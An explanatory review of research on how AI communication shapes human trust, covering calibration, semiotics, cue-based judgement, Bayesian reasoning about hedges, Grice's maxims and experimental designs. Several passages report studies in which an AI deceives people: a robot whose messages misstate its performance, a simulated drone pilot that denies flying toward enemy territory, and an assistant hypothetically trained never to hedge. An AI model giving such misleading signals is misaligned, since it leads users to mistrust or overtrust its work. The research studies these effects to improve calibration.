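# How communication shapes trust between people and AI

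## What trust, calibration and signs mean

Trust between people and AI is a subject of human factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. People who work with an AI rarely see how it produces its output, so they use what it shows them, such as an answer, a stated confidence or a warning, to decide whether to act on that output or do the job themselves.

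In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had participants steer a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints, ten of which had potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to let the drone inspect the road automatically or to look at a picture and make the report themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather, while the researchers had designed the pictures so that people judging by eye would average more than 75%. An indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. Participants who had begun overusing the automatic inspection kept doing so when the indicator was their only warning.

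The information they needed was on the screen the whole time, but it made no difference. Explaining what went wrong requires distinguishing a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Most researchers in the field start from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the AI says or does. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

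Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or the operator's confidence in their own skill. The objection matters for the study of messages because a message can change how someone feels about an AI without changing their choices, and an experiment that records only button presses will miss that effect.

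Trust without reliance is fairly common. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes rely on automation they don't much trust. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter in a report from the US National Academies, quotes an argument that people may do well to rely on an AI that performs a task worse than they would, because this frees their attention for something more important. An inspector who presses "Auto" in the fog while helping a stranded driver may not trust the drone much.

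Trustworthiness is how far an AI deserves trust on a given task, regardless of how much people trust it. Lee and See give examples from industry where the two didn't match. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Heavy use of an AI therefore doesn't prove that people have judged it well. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that badly calibrated trust can also produce high reliance.

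Some researchers divide the behaviour further. In *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) use "compliance" to mean adopting a decision that the AI recommends, and "reliance" to mean leaving matters to the AI when no human input seems necessary. One of their examples is airport security, where a face-recognition system proposes "match" or "mismatch" and an agent approves or vetoes it. An agent complies by stopping a traveller because the system proposes "mismatch", but relies on the system in the narrow sense by no longer looking at faces because it has flagged nobody all morning. Where the difference does not matter, "reliance" covers both.

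### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the AI's actual trustworthiness. Two quantities are enough to state it. Let *p* be the AI's true chance of success on a task and *t* the person's estimate of that chance. The calibration error is then

*t* − *p*

A positive error is overtrust, a negative error is undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust), and a person with zero error is calibrated. Suppose an inspector first uses the drone in sunshine and settles on *t* = 0.9. If fog then lowers *p* to 0.5 and the inspector's estimate stays the same, the inspector overtrusts the drone by 0.4. A colleague who first used the drone in fog and keeps an estimate of 0.5 in sunshine undertrusts it by 0.4.

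Treating trust as a probability estimate is a simplification, because the estimate is a belief about performance, and in Lee and See's chain trust is an attitude based on such beliefs. But the simplification makes the consequences easy to work out.

Whether someone chooses badly depends on the error in their trust, their own chance of success without the AI, *h*, and their self-confidence, *c*, which is what they believe that chance to be. If only success on the task matters, people should hand it over when *p* is greater than *h*, but they actually do so when *t* is greater than *c*. With *h* at 0.75, choosing the automatic inspection in fog lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, which means about five extra wrong reports over 20 foggy checkpoints. An inspector who believes the drone is right 90% of the time when it is right 80% of the time is also overtrusting, but loses no accuracy because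 the drone is the better choice at either rate.

Okamura and Yamada built their detector on this comparison. Nobody can observe *t* directly, so they redefined overtrust as a person rating the AI above themselves (*t* > *c*) when they are actually better (*h* > *p*). Undertrust reverses both inequalities. The person's choice reveals whether *t* or *c* is higher, but the experimenter has to know or estimate whether *h* or *p* is. This definition is practical, but it can count people as overtrusting when they judge the AI accurately. For example, an inspector might correctly put the drone's reliability at 0.5 but put their own at only 0.4, when it is really above 0.5. If they press "Auto", the detector registers overtrust even though their calibration error is zero. Their mistake is about their own ability, so no message about the drone's reliability would correct it.

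Calibration on average is not enough either. If half the checkpoints are foggy, the drone's overall success rate is 70%, and an inspector who holds *t* at 0.7 throughout is perfectly calibrated in the long run. They know their own success rate is 75%, so they inspect everything by hand and score 75%. They would score 82.5% if they used the drone in sunshine and inspected by hand in fog. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function in use (functional) and to the present moment (temporal). Both matter for appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

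The importance of calibration depends on the task. The National Academies, drawing on work by the human factors researchers Erin Chiou and John Lee, note that calibration makes no difference when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated. If both fail in the same fog, for example, switching between them gains nothing. *Between map and maze*, a review of trust in healthcare AI, raises a more basic doubt by observing that "overtrust" and "undertrust" presuppose a right amount of trust for each system. There is a right amount for potholes, because somebody can check the road. Where people disagree about what counts as success, *p* has no single value, and the two words become less precise.

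### Purpose, process and performance

People need information to estimate the AI's chances of success. Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds, and a message from the pothole drone could contain any of them.

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past. Example: "Correct at 5 of the last 10 checkpoints."
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Example: "This inspection looks for dark patches in the camera image. Fog hides their edges."
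- **Purpose** is why its designers made it, and whether people are using it as they intended. Example: "For a first screening of roads in clear daylight. Not for declaring a road safe."

People use one kind of information to infer another. An inspector can infer something about the method from repeated misses in fog, and can use knowledge of the method to predict trouble at dusk before any failure has occurred. A performance record alone can't support such predictions for conditions it doesn't cover. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one, and that it suffers when the kinds of information contradict each other.

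Purpose has had the least attention. *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023), a doctoral dissertation supervised by John Lee, argues that it deserves more as AI systems go from being tools to teammates. Researchers studying tools could usually assume that the person and the machine shared a goal, but they can't assume this about a team with several people and several AI systems.

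These messages can change people's trust even when they are false. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, ran an online search-and-rescue game in which players decided after each of ten rounds whether to accept a robot's finds, without seeing its latest score. In one version, the robot scored well in every round but began saying after the third that it would not be able to identify targets accurately. The number of players accepting its finds fell from 23 to 13. In another version, the robot lost points every round, apologised and promised to do better, and the number rose from 10 to 18. In both versions, the messages moved trust away from what the robot's performance justified, though the test was small and preliminary, and players learned to ignore the messages within two rounds.

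### Signs

The robot's misleading messages had a large effect, while the drone's accurate indicator had none. We can describe this difference using semiotics, the study of signs and how they come to mean something to someone.

The most useful definition of a sign here comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes him as saying that a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". This involves three elements: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and the interpretant, which is roughly the understanding that the sign produces in whoever reads it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, a molehill on a lawn is the sign, the mole is the object, and the gardener's understanding that there is a mole is the interpretant. In Peirce's view, nothing is signified without an interpretation.

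The drone's indicator can be analysed in the same way as the molehill. The sign is the reading on the screen, the object is the inspection's current chance of being right, and the interpretant is whatever the participant makes of the reading. Trust can go wrong at the link from object to sign or at the link from sign to interpretant. In the drone experiment the first link held, since the reading fell when the reliability fell. But participants either overlooked the reading or saw it and did not apply it to their next choice, and we cannot tell which from their choices alone. In the rescue game, players understood the messages as the experimenters intended, but the link from object to sign had broken. A clearer display might help in the first case but would make things worse in the second.

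Peirce also sorted signs by what connects them to their objects:

| Type | What connects sign and object | Example from Peirce | Example from an AI interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | A shared quality, such as likeness | A portrait | The road picture shown with the drone's verdict |
| Index | A causal or factual connection | A weathercock | A reliability reading that moves with the drone's actual reliability |
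| Symbol | A convention | The word "man" | The written warning "This choice might not be a good idea" |

A sign can belong to more than one type. The road picture resembles the road, but if a camera took it, light from the road also produced it, so it is an index too. The distinction between index and symbol matters most for trust. When a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", the sentence is a symbol that anyone who knows English can read. Many readers will treat it as an index, like a thermometer reading. This is justified only if the stated number rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right, and readers can't tell from the wording whether it does.

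The triad, the three types of sign, and the examples of the molehill, the portrait and the weathercock are standard sign theory. The AI examples are an application of that theory. Okamura and Yamada did not classify their display in Peirce's terms, and someone else might classify parts of it differently. *Assistive technologies and habit development* also applies Peirce's semiotics to technology, analysing a digital system for handling medication.

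### Chiou and Lee's four parts

In 2021, Chiou and John Lee, who also co-wrote Lee and See, brought the word "semiotics" into the study of trust in automation. They write about "trusting" as a process between two parties, whereas earlier work had mostly treated trust as a level to measure and adjust. Their account has four parts, set within the goals that surround the work.

The decision situation covers what each party can choose, what follows from each combination of choices, and how much one party's outcome depends on what the other does. Researchers often draw it as a two-by-two table. Semiotics, in Li's summary, covers the type of information the parties convey as they interact. Sequence is the order and timing of their decisions, which they may make together, in turns or in no fixed order. Strategy covers the courses of action that encourage cooperation in a given situation.

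The drone task is simple in all four respects: only the person has a real choice, the drone is meant to produce the accurate report the person wants, the same question comes up 30 times, and the person's strategy is a rule for when to press which button. Suppose the drone also works for a second client and its battery is running low. The message "Inspection complete" could then mean that the road has been covered properly, or that the drone is needed elsewhere. A sensible inspector will read the message differently, even though its wording and the drone's accuracy are the same, because the situation has changed and the goals may now differ. The National Academies, following Chiou and Lee, call the first kind of case coordination, where the parties only have to fit their actions together, and the second cooperation, where they have to negotiate between goals. In cooperation, trust directly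 affects the outcome of the decision.

The semiotic part adds meaning to the account. Calibration error measures how far a person's estimate is from the truth, but it does not show which sign led them there or why the same sign led someone else to a different estimate. Li's summary of the framework does not depend on Peirce, whose triad is one way of filling in this part. The framework's supporters also do not think better signs would be enough. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that an AI must also be responsive, adapting to the person and the situation.

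The two-party view also makes it easier to notice that people give off signs. Okamura and Yamada's software treated each press of "Auto" in bad weather as a sign of overtrust, and displayed a warning when a participant did it twice within three checkpoints. That reading could be wrong, as with the inspector who knew exactly how poor the drone was but thought their own eyesight was worse.

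## How people judge an AI from the cues it gives

Okamura and Yamada's software could only infer people's trust from their button presses. People who work with an AI likewise have to infer its chance of being right from cues, which are any observable features of the AI or its messages.

People often judge each other from cues. Someone might meet a talkative stranger in bright clothes and conclude that the stranger is an extravert. Psychologists have models of when such judgements are accurate. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) adapted two of these models, by Egon Brunswik and David Funder, into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which covers how people judge AI systems.

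### From the AI to trust

The model starts with the system's actual trustworthiness, which depends on facts about the system and on what the person needs from it. For example, two people might each want an app that can classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. An app that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin would meet that standard for a light-skinned user but not for a dark-skinned one. Standards also vary between users. A novice might benefit from an app that is right 85% of the time, while an expert might have no use for one below 95%.

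Users of the skin app see cues such as its interface, its logo, a published accuracy figure and its assessments of their own moles. They use these cues to judge how trustworthy the app is, and this perceived trustworthiness is the *t* in the calibration error. Schlicker and colleagues compare it to a checklist of requirements on which the person ticks some boxes, crosses others and leaves the rest blank. Whether the ticks and crosses are right depends on four conditions, and the app could fail to meet any of them.

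A cue has to be relevant, meaning that it varies with how good the system is. The fame of the company behind the app is a weak cue, however carefully a user considers it, because a famous company can release a poor classifier.

Relevant cues also have to be available. The dark-skinned user needs to know the app's accuracy on dark skin, which is 80%. If three-quarters of the test images showed light skin, the app's overall accuracy would be about 91%. If the company published only that overall figure, the user would have no way to find out the figure for dark skin.

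Then the user has to detect the cue. The company might publish both figures, but behind a faint link at the bottom of a settings page, where users could miss them. Time pressure, mood and limited attention can also keep people from noticing even a clearly displayed cue.

Finally, the user has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight, which Schlicker and colleagues call utilisation. Suppose the user finds the 80% figure but disregards it because a dermatologist has confirmed the app's last three verdicts. An app that is right 80% of the time has about a one in two chance of getting three verdicts in a row right, so those successes are a poor reason to ignore a large test.

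These failures need different remedies. Publishing more figures helps only with availability, so it would not have helped the pothole inspectors, who had a relevant indicator on the screen throughout. In Peirce's terms, relevance concerns the link from object to sign, while detection and utilisation concern the link from sign to interpretant.

In the model, trust depends not only on a favourable judgement but also on how ready the person is to trust things in general. It also involves accepting the uncertainty left by the blank boxes. Someone who trusts the skin app may still see a dermatologist, because a missed melanoma is so dangerous.

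### What a cue is worth

The model doesn't give a number for how far a cue should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule does. Suppose an AI assistant answers 80% of questions correctly. It hedges, with a phrase such as "I'm not certain about this", on 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It writes polished prose in 95% of its right answers and also in 95% of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 questions, the counts are:

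| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| With a hedge | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Without a hedge | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| In polished prose | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| In clumsy prose | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A reader who knows these rates should start at 80%, drop to 40% on seeing a hedge, and rise to 90% on seeing none. The prose should make no difference. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

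odds after the cue = odds before × (rate of the cue among right answers ÷ rate among wrong answers)

The assistant starts at odds of 4 to 1. A hedge multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.60, which gives 2 to 3, or 40%. The absence of a hedge multiplies them by 0.90/0.40, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Polish multiplies them by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

A cue is **diagnostic** if it occurs at different rates with right and wrong answers, so that the ratio of the two rates is not 1. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the cue should change the reader's belief that the answer is right. A non-diagnostic cue should not change that belief, however often it appears or however impressive it looks. For example, a notice under every answer that "AI can make mistakes" is true, and may correct someone who thought the assistant infallible, but it can't help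 anyone tell right answers from wrong ones because it appears under all of them.

How much a cue should change someone's trust in an answer also depends on how accurate they already expect the assistant to be. If a better assistant is right 95% of the time and hedges on right and wrong answers at the same rates as the first, its hedged answers still have a 76% chance of being right. A reader who discards every hedged answer would treat both assistants alike.

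The hedge improves resolution, meaning that it helps the reader tell more reliable answers from less reliable ones. It leaves the assistant's average accuracy at 80%, because the assistant is right on 40% of the one in five answers it hedges and 90% of the rest. If the reader can answer 75% of the questions alone, taking over whenever the assistant hedges gets 87% of them right, compared with 80% for accepting every answer. The gain disappears if the hedged questions are hard for both and the reader gets only 40% of them right.

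Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that 99% accuracy in testing doesn't help anyone decide whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the system gets wrong. The figure gives people a starting estimate, but they need information about the particular case to adjust it. The paper's survey of the research covers several kinds of such information, including the system's record on similar cases, the change in the input that would have reversed its answer, and a warning that the case is unlike anything in its training data. That warning can cancel other cues, and Cancro and colleagues think high confidence should count for nothing when the system is also probably dealing with unfamiliar input.

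### Careful reading and rules of thumb

Few readers know the rates in the table, and fewer would do the calculation. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes what people do instead, using a model called MATCH that draws on research into how people judge websites. People get cues from an AI system's output, from displays meant to make it transparent (accuracy figures, documentation, explanations), and from the way they interact with it, including how it looks. They can process these cues systematically, by examining the content and thinking about what it implies, or heuristically, by applying a rule of thumb.

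Whether people examine an AI's cues carefully or rely on a quick impression depends largely on their motivation and ability. Liao and Sundar imagine an app called HealthChecker that suggests diagnoses. Eric, one of its users, needs a diagnosis a few times a year, knows little about medicine or AI, and likes new technology. Jessie, another user, is a primary care doctor who is wary of AI. When the app explains a diagnosis, Jessie has the medical knowledge to check the explanation, while Eric is more likely to take the presence of an explanation as a good sign.

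Liao and Sundar call Eric's inference the explainability heuristic, by which people judge a system capable because it explains itself. Under the numeric heuristic, people take numbers as evidence of algorithmic intelligence. Under the machine heuristic, they believe machines are more reliable than people, and under the authority heuristic, they habitually go along with experts or official bodies. In Bayesian terms, a reader who uses any of these heuristics assumes something about the ratio without having checked it. If the assumption is roughly correct, the heuristic saves effort and does little harm, and Liao and Sundar accept that nobody can read everything carefully.

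People tend to think better of an AI that agrees with them, and Liao and Sundar suggest that this may be acceptable for experts but not for novices. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its errors are independent of the user's. If a doctor is right 90% of the time, agreement between the two raises the chance that the AI is right to 97%. A novice who is only guessing will agree with half of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so agreement leaves the chance at 80%, though the novice may find it just as reassuring.

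People also depart from the Bayesian reader in other well-documented ways. When the web researcher B. J. Fogg surveyed 2,500 people about how they judged the credibility of websites, they mentioned the "design look" more often than anything else. Schlicker and colleagues cite similar findings for automated systems, where people who know little about the task may take a high-quality interface or a popular company's logo as a sign of accuracy. A human-like manner can also raise trust, though a designer can give one to any system, capable or not.

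People also give more weight to errors at the start of an interaction than to later ones, which is a mistake. If the AI's ability is constant, two errors in 20 answers are the same evidence in any order, and if its ability has changed, perhaps after an update, recent errors should count for more.

The preference for personal experience over large-scale tests is easier to defend, because it is a mistake only to the extent that the tests covered cases like the user's own. Suppose the assistant got 800 of 1,000 test questions right and then got three of a user's first five questions wrong. If the user's questions resemble the test questions, the combined record is 802 out of 1,005, which is still 79.8%, and the user should hardly react. But the questions may differ. The dark-skinned user of the melanoma app, for example, could learn more from a few dozen verdicts on their own skin than from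 the published 91%.

People often disagree about the same system because they can read its cues in many ways. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues examined how people judged medical agents built on language models. They traced the differences to participants' standards and benchmarks, their informal theories of how such systems work, their views of the risks and benefits, and how they found and used cues. The same message will therefore not produce the same level of trust in everyone.

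### Cues that are hard to fake

So far the rates in the table have been fixed, but developers can change them. If a developer trained the assistant never to hedge but left its ability unchanged, all 1,000 answers would look like the group that used to be right 90% of the time, but only 80% of them would be right. Users who had learned to rely on unhedged answers would overtrust the assistant by ten percentage points.

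Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something that bears on the system's trustworthiness, and it leads its intended users to well-calibrated trust. Truthfulness is the hardest of these conditions for outsiders to secure. To address it, they draw on costly signalling theory, which holds that signals between parties with a motive to deceive stay reliable when those who lack the advertised quality would find them too difficult to send. They therefore want the industry to favour cues that are hard to present believably, such as thorough documentation, a record of audits or certification by an established review board. Polished prose and a friendly greeting don't meet this standard, because any system built on a good language model can produce them.

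The argument for expensive cues is good, but expense alone doesn't make a cue informative. The cue also has to cost more for companies with something to hide. An audit meets this condition if poor systems tend to fail it. An elaborate display of explanations costs a company with a poor model about as much as a company with a good one, so it mainly shows that the company could afford it. Liao and Sundar count user-friendly explanation displays among the more expensive cues, but warn that explanations can trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. They also acknowledge that expensive requirements could squeeze out smaller companies.

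Schlicker and colleagues distinguish primary cues, which come from the system itself, from secondary cues, such as certificates, which come from somebody else's assessment of it. Secondary cues save a great deal of work, and most people couldn't evaluate the technical documentation anyway, but these cues depend on the assessor's standards. A certificate stating that the melanoma app exceeds 90% accuracy overall could be honest and expensive to obtain, and still mislead the dark-skinned user. Secondary cues can also repeat one another. If a colleague recommends the app because of the certificate, a user who treats the recommendation as further evidence counts the certificate twice.

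### Reading an AI as a speaker

Many cues from present-day AI are sentences, and people bring expectations to sentences that they don't bring to a gauge. The philosopher Paul Grice described these expectations in 1975. He argued that conversation is a cooperative activity in which speakers contribute what its purpose requires, and he divided this into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
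- Quality: don't state what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly.

*Conversational Concurrency* (2024) argues that Grice's maxims are better understood as presumptions that listeners rely on than as advice to speakers. Because listeners presume cooperation, they can infer more than the words state. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. If a coding assistant reports that some of the tests pass, the user concludes that others fail, although the sentence would also be literally true if they all passed.

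This explains why a missing hedge can be so persuasive. A listener who assumes the speaker follows the maxim of quality takes a flat statement to have adequate evidence behind it, and one who assumes the maxim of quantity expects a speaker with doubts to mention them. That inference is roughly justified for the assistant in the table, because it hedges on most of its wrong answers. It isn't justified for an assistant that never hedges, although that assistant's statements read the same way.

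Linguists have a formula for the listener's side of this. In the version that Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, use, a listener who hears an utterance *u* judges how likely it is that the speaker means *p* by

*L*(*p* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *p*) × *P*(*p*)

Here *P*(*p*) is how plausible the listener found *p* beforehand, *S*(*u* | *p*) is how likely a speaker who meant *p* would be to choose the words *u*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule again, with a model of the speaker in place of the table's rates. Readers built their model of speakers mostly from other people, so it may not fit a machine.

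People seem to apply Grice's maxims to machines. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) had 23 people talk to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and discuss the experience with a researcher. The researchers identified over 700 exchanges that might have violated a maxim, and many of the participants' explicit complaints came from such violations. The count is probably higher because the researchers were looking for violations. They also found problems that fit none of the maxims.

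The maxims also depend on common ground, the information that people in a conversation assume they share, because how much to say depends on what the listener already knows. *Must AI Spell It Out?* tested whether people use common ground to fill in what an AI leaves out. Its 114 participants monitored 24 changing numbers for four delivery drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about most or only a few of the problems to come. For one group, a voice assistant announced every problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") until it ran out of time. For the other, it took account of the briefing and might say only "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with drone 3. It used the time saved to mention something else.

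Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the adaptive assistant, they detected more problems, detected them sooner, and more often rated its help as useful. The largest gain came in scenes where participants had heard about only a few problems beforehand. In those scenes, the adaptive assistant drew their attention to more problems that were new to them. Simulations had instead predicted that the best-briefed listeners would gain most.

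Such brevity may lead users to mistake an omission for an oversight and think less of the system. Das and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people received the same ambiguous message, attributed either to a person or to ChatGPT. They inferred less unstated meaning when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated its ability to communicate highly. They apparently thought ChatGPT was capable but didn't expect it to cooperate. The drone participants may have done better because they had briefings and a clear shared task.

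In *Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design*, Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser (2025) combine the Trustworthiness Assessment Model with Grice's maxims, common ground, and work from psychology and ethics. They use these to derive six guidelines for making relevant trustworthiness cues available. They draw on ideas about conversation because the same system can look more or less trustworthy depending on the organisation around it and the circumstances of the moment. They suggest that designers could also use the guidelines to check how well an existing system lets people assess it.

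For the melanoma app, the maxim of quality means claiming only the accuracy that the tests support, and relation means reporting that accuracy for skin like the user's. Quantity means giving that figure without the 12 other metrics, and manner means putting it beside the verdict in words that a patient understands. These choices address relevance, availability and detection, and make correct utilisation more likely.

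Grice's maxims still leave a good deal to judgement. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that the maxims alone can't settle how a conversational agent should speak, because what satisfies them varies with the context. The right amount of information for one person could be too much for another. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) argues that Grice had in mind conversations between equals, unlike conversations with an AI, and adds maxims of benevolence and transparency. Both additions address something Grice could mostly take for granted between people, that the listener has some idea what kind of speaker they are dealing with and what that speaker wants.

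## How experiments test the effect of a message

Grice's maxims and Bayes' rule suggest how a sensible listener would read an AI's messages. To find out how people actually read them, researchers give participants an AI to work with, vary what it tells them, and record what they think and do.

### Holding performance fixed

Suppose a hospital updates its diagnostic software so that it explains its suggestions, and doctors start accepting more of them. The explanations may have persuaded the doctors, but the update may also have made the software more accurate, and the doctors may have noticed. An experiment can separate these possibilities by giving two groups of doctors the same cases and suggestions, including the same mistakes, and showing explanations to only one group. If the researchers assign doctors to the groups at random and test enough of them, they can attribute a difference in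 acceptance to the explanations.

Testing hedges takes more care, because their value depends on where they appear. The assistant in the earlier example answered 1,000 questions and hedged on 200 of its answers, 120 of which were wrong. Comparing it with an assistant that never hedges would mix two effects, since the hedges mark the doubtful answers and also make the assistant sound more cautious overall. A third group could see the same answers with 200 hedges placed at random, so that about 160 fall on right answers and 40 on wrong ones. Researchers could then compare the two groups that see hedges to find out how much people gain from well-placed hedges, and whether people who get feedback learn to ignore meaningless ones.

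Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, repeat a warning from an earlier researcher, Miller, that a study must vary how trustworthy the AI is as well as the message. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the message calibrated trust or only changed it. Suppose a message raises the average trust rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 for a system that is right 90% of the time. If it raises trust just as much for a system that is right 60% of the time, it is merely persuasive. A calibrating message would widen the gap between the two systems' ratings.

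Ewart de Visser and colleagues lowered a system's reliability from 100% to 67%, 50% and then 0%, and measured how much people's ratings changed. In studies of single answers, researchers can similarly compare people's ratings when the AI is right with their ratings when it is wrong.

### One person and an adviser

A common design, called a judge-advisor system, comes from psychological research on how people take advice. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer with or without the message under test, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's.

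The tasks are usually short questions with known answers, so researchers can run them with large groups and control every word that participants see. The average study in the review had 309 participants. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's first, unaided predictions to calculate the best anyone could do by combining the person's information with the AI's. When a message fails to improve decisions, this benchmark can help researchers tell whether the message is bad or whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes and have little to gain from each other.

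Asking for a first answer, however, makes people think about the problem before they see the advice. People rarely write down their own answer before asking a chatbot. The request may reduce overreliance, or it may lead people to defend a choice they have already made, so the rates of reliance in these studies may differ from everyday rates.

The design also leaves out most of what happens in a conversation. The AI's advice usually doesn't depend on anything the participant says, and no other teammate is waiting for the result. The design therefore works well for studying confidence statements and explanations, but poorly for studying status reports or the timing of messages.

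### Simulated teams and hidden people

Researchers study teamwork in testbeds where people and AI depend on each other. One at Arizona State University simulates the ground crew of a military reconnaissance drone. Three crew members communicate by text chat. The navigator sends the flight plan to the pilot, the pilot agrees on altitude and airspeed with the photographer, and the photographer takes pictures of the targets and reports whether the pictures are good. If a message arrives late, the team can miss a photograph.

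*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) describes three experiments with this crew, each with a different kind of pilot. In the first, an ordinary participant flew the drone in all 20 teams, but the researchers told the other two members in half the teams that the pilot was a synthetic agent. This isolates the effect of the label, since the pilots were equally capable on average. Cooke and Myers (2013) made a similar comparison in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, telling some crews that their third member was a synthetic agent and others that it was a person in another place. In their preliminary observations, people ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it more tersely.

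The second experiment used a real software agent with limited ability to communicate. The pilot was this agent in ten teams, another participant in ten, and a trained experimenter in ten. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* explains that the experimenter focused on sending and receiving information promptly. The teams with the software agent coordinated rigidly, while those with the experimenter were more flexible and performed better. The pilot's habits also changed how the other two team members communicated.

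The effect of a message on trust is harder to isolate in a crew than in an adviser study, where the AI's answers stay the same whatever message accompanies them. When a pilot times a message better, that changes what the others send back, and so how well the pilot can fly. Researchers can measure the effect on the whole team, but they can't easily tell whether people trust the pilot more because of the message or because of the better flying.

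The third experiment was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the AI. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues recruited 44 people for 22 crews and told them that the pilot was synthetic. In fact, a trained experimenter typed the pilot's messages, using a restricted vocabulary like that of a real agent. Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, a week or two apart. The researchers also introduced failures, in which the shared display broke down or the pilot didn't understand a message.

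Trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions in low-, medium- and high-performing crews alike, and the low-performing crews trusted it least. The researchers gave out the trust questionnaire only twice, after missions 4 and 10, and they staged a cyber-attack in the last ten minutes of mission 10. During the attack, the drone flew towards enemy territory while the pilot denied that it was going there. Participants rated their trust soon afterwards. Because every crew went through this, the study can't show whether trust fell because people got to know their AI teammate over time or because of the attack and the earlier failures. It also can't show whether low trust made crews perform badly or bad performance lowered their trust.

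A hidden person can produce messages that no available system produces reliably, and can make a chosen mistake at a chosen moment. But that person also understands more than the script allows, usually knows what the researchers hope to find, and may unintentionally react to a participant's tone. A strict script limits these problems but makes the conversation less natural. The drone crews, for example, had to write to the pilot from templates of permitted phrases. Language models can now replace the hidden person, but they are harder to keep to a script.

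Search-and-rescue games give people a stronger reason to talk. Cooke has presented a version built in the video game Minecraft, in which a hidden person plays a robot that searches a collapsed building for victims. The human rescuer stands outside with the map, so each has information the other needs. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* puts one person in charge of two groups of software agents, so researchers can ask separately about trust in an agent, its group and the whole team.

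Grid worlds are simpler still. People and agents move around a flat map divided into squares, fetching objects or clearing obstacles. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) surveys testbeds that researchers have built from scratch, such as Blocks World for Teams, and others based on commercial or open-source games. Because grid worlds are small, researchers can work out the best plan and check whether each message from the agent was true. But players have little to lose except points, and they can often see whether the agent is doing its job.

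### Asking people how much they trust the AI

In about 40% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured trust by asking people about it. In another 26% they recorded behaviour, in 20% they did both, and the rest had no user study.

The most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested whether the scores change with an AI's described performance or integrity. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Some read that it performed well or acted with integrity, and others that it did not. Trust scores differed between these versions by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations,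 a very large effect. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the application. A three-item version gave similar results and is short enough to use repeatedly during a task.

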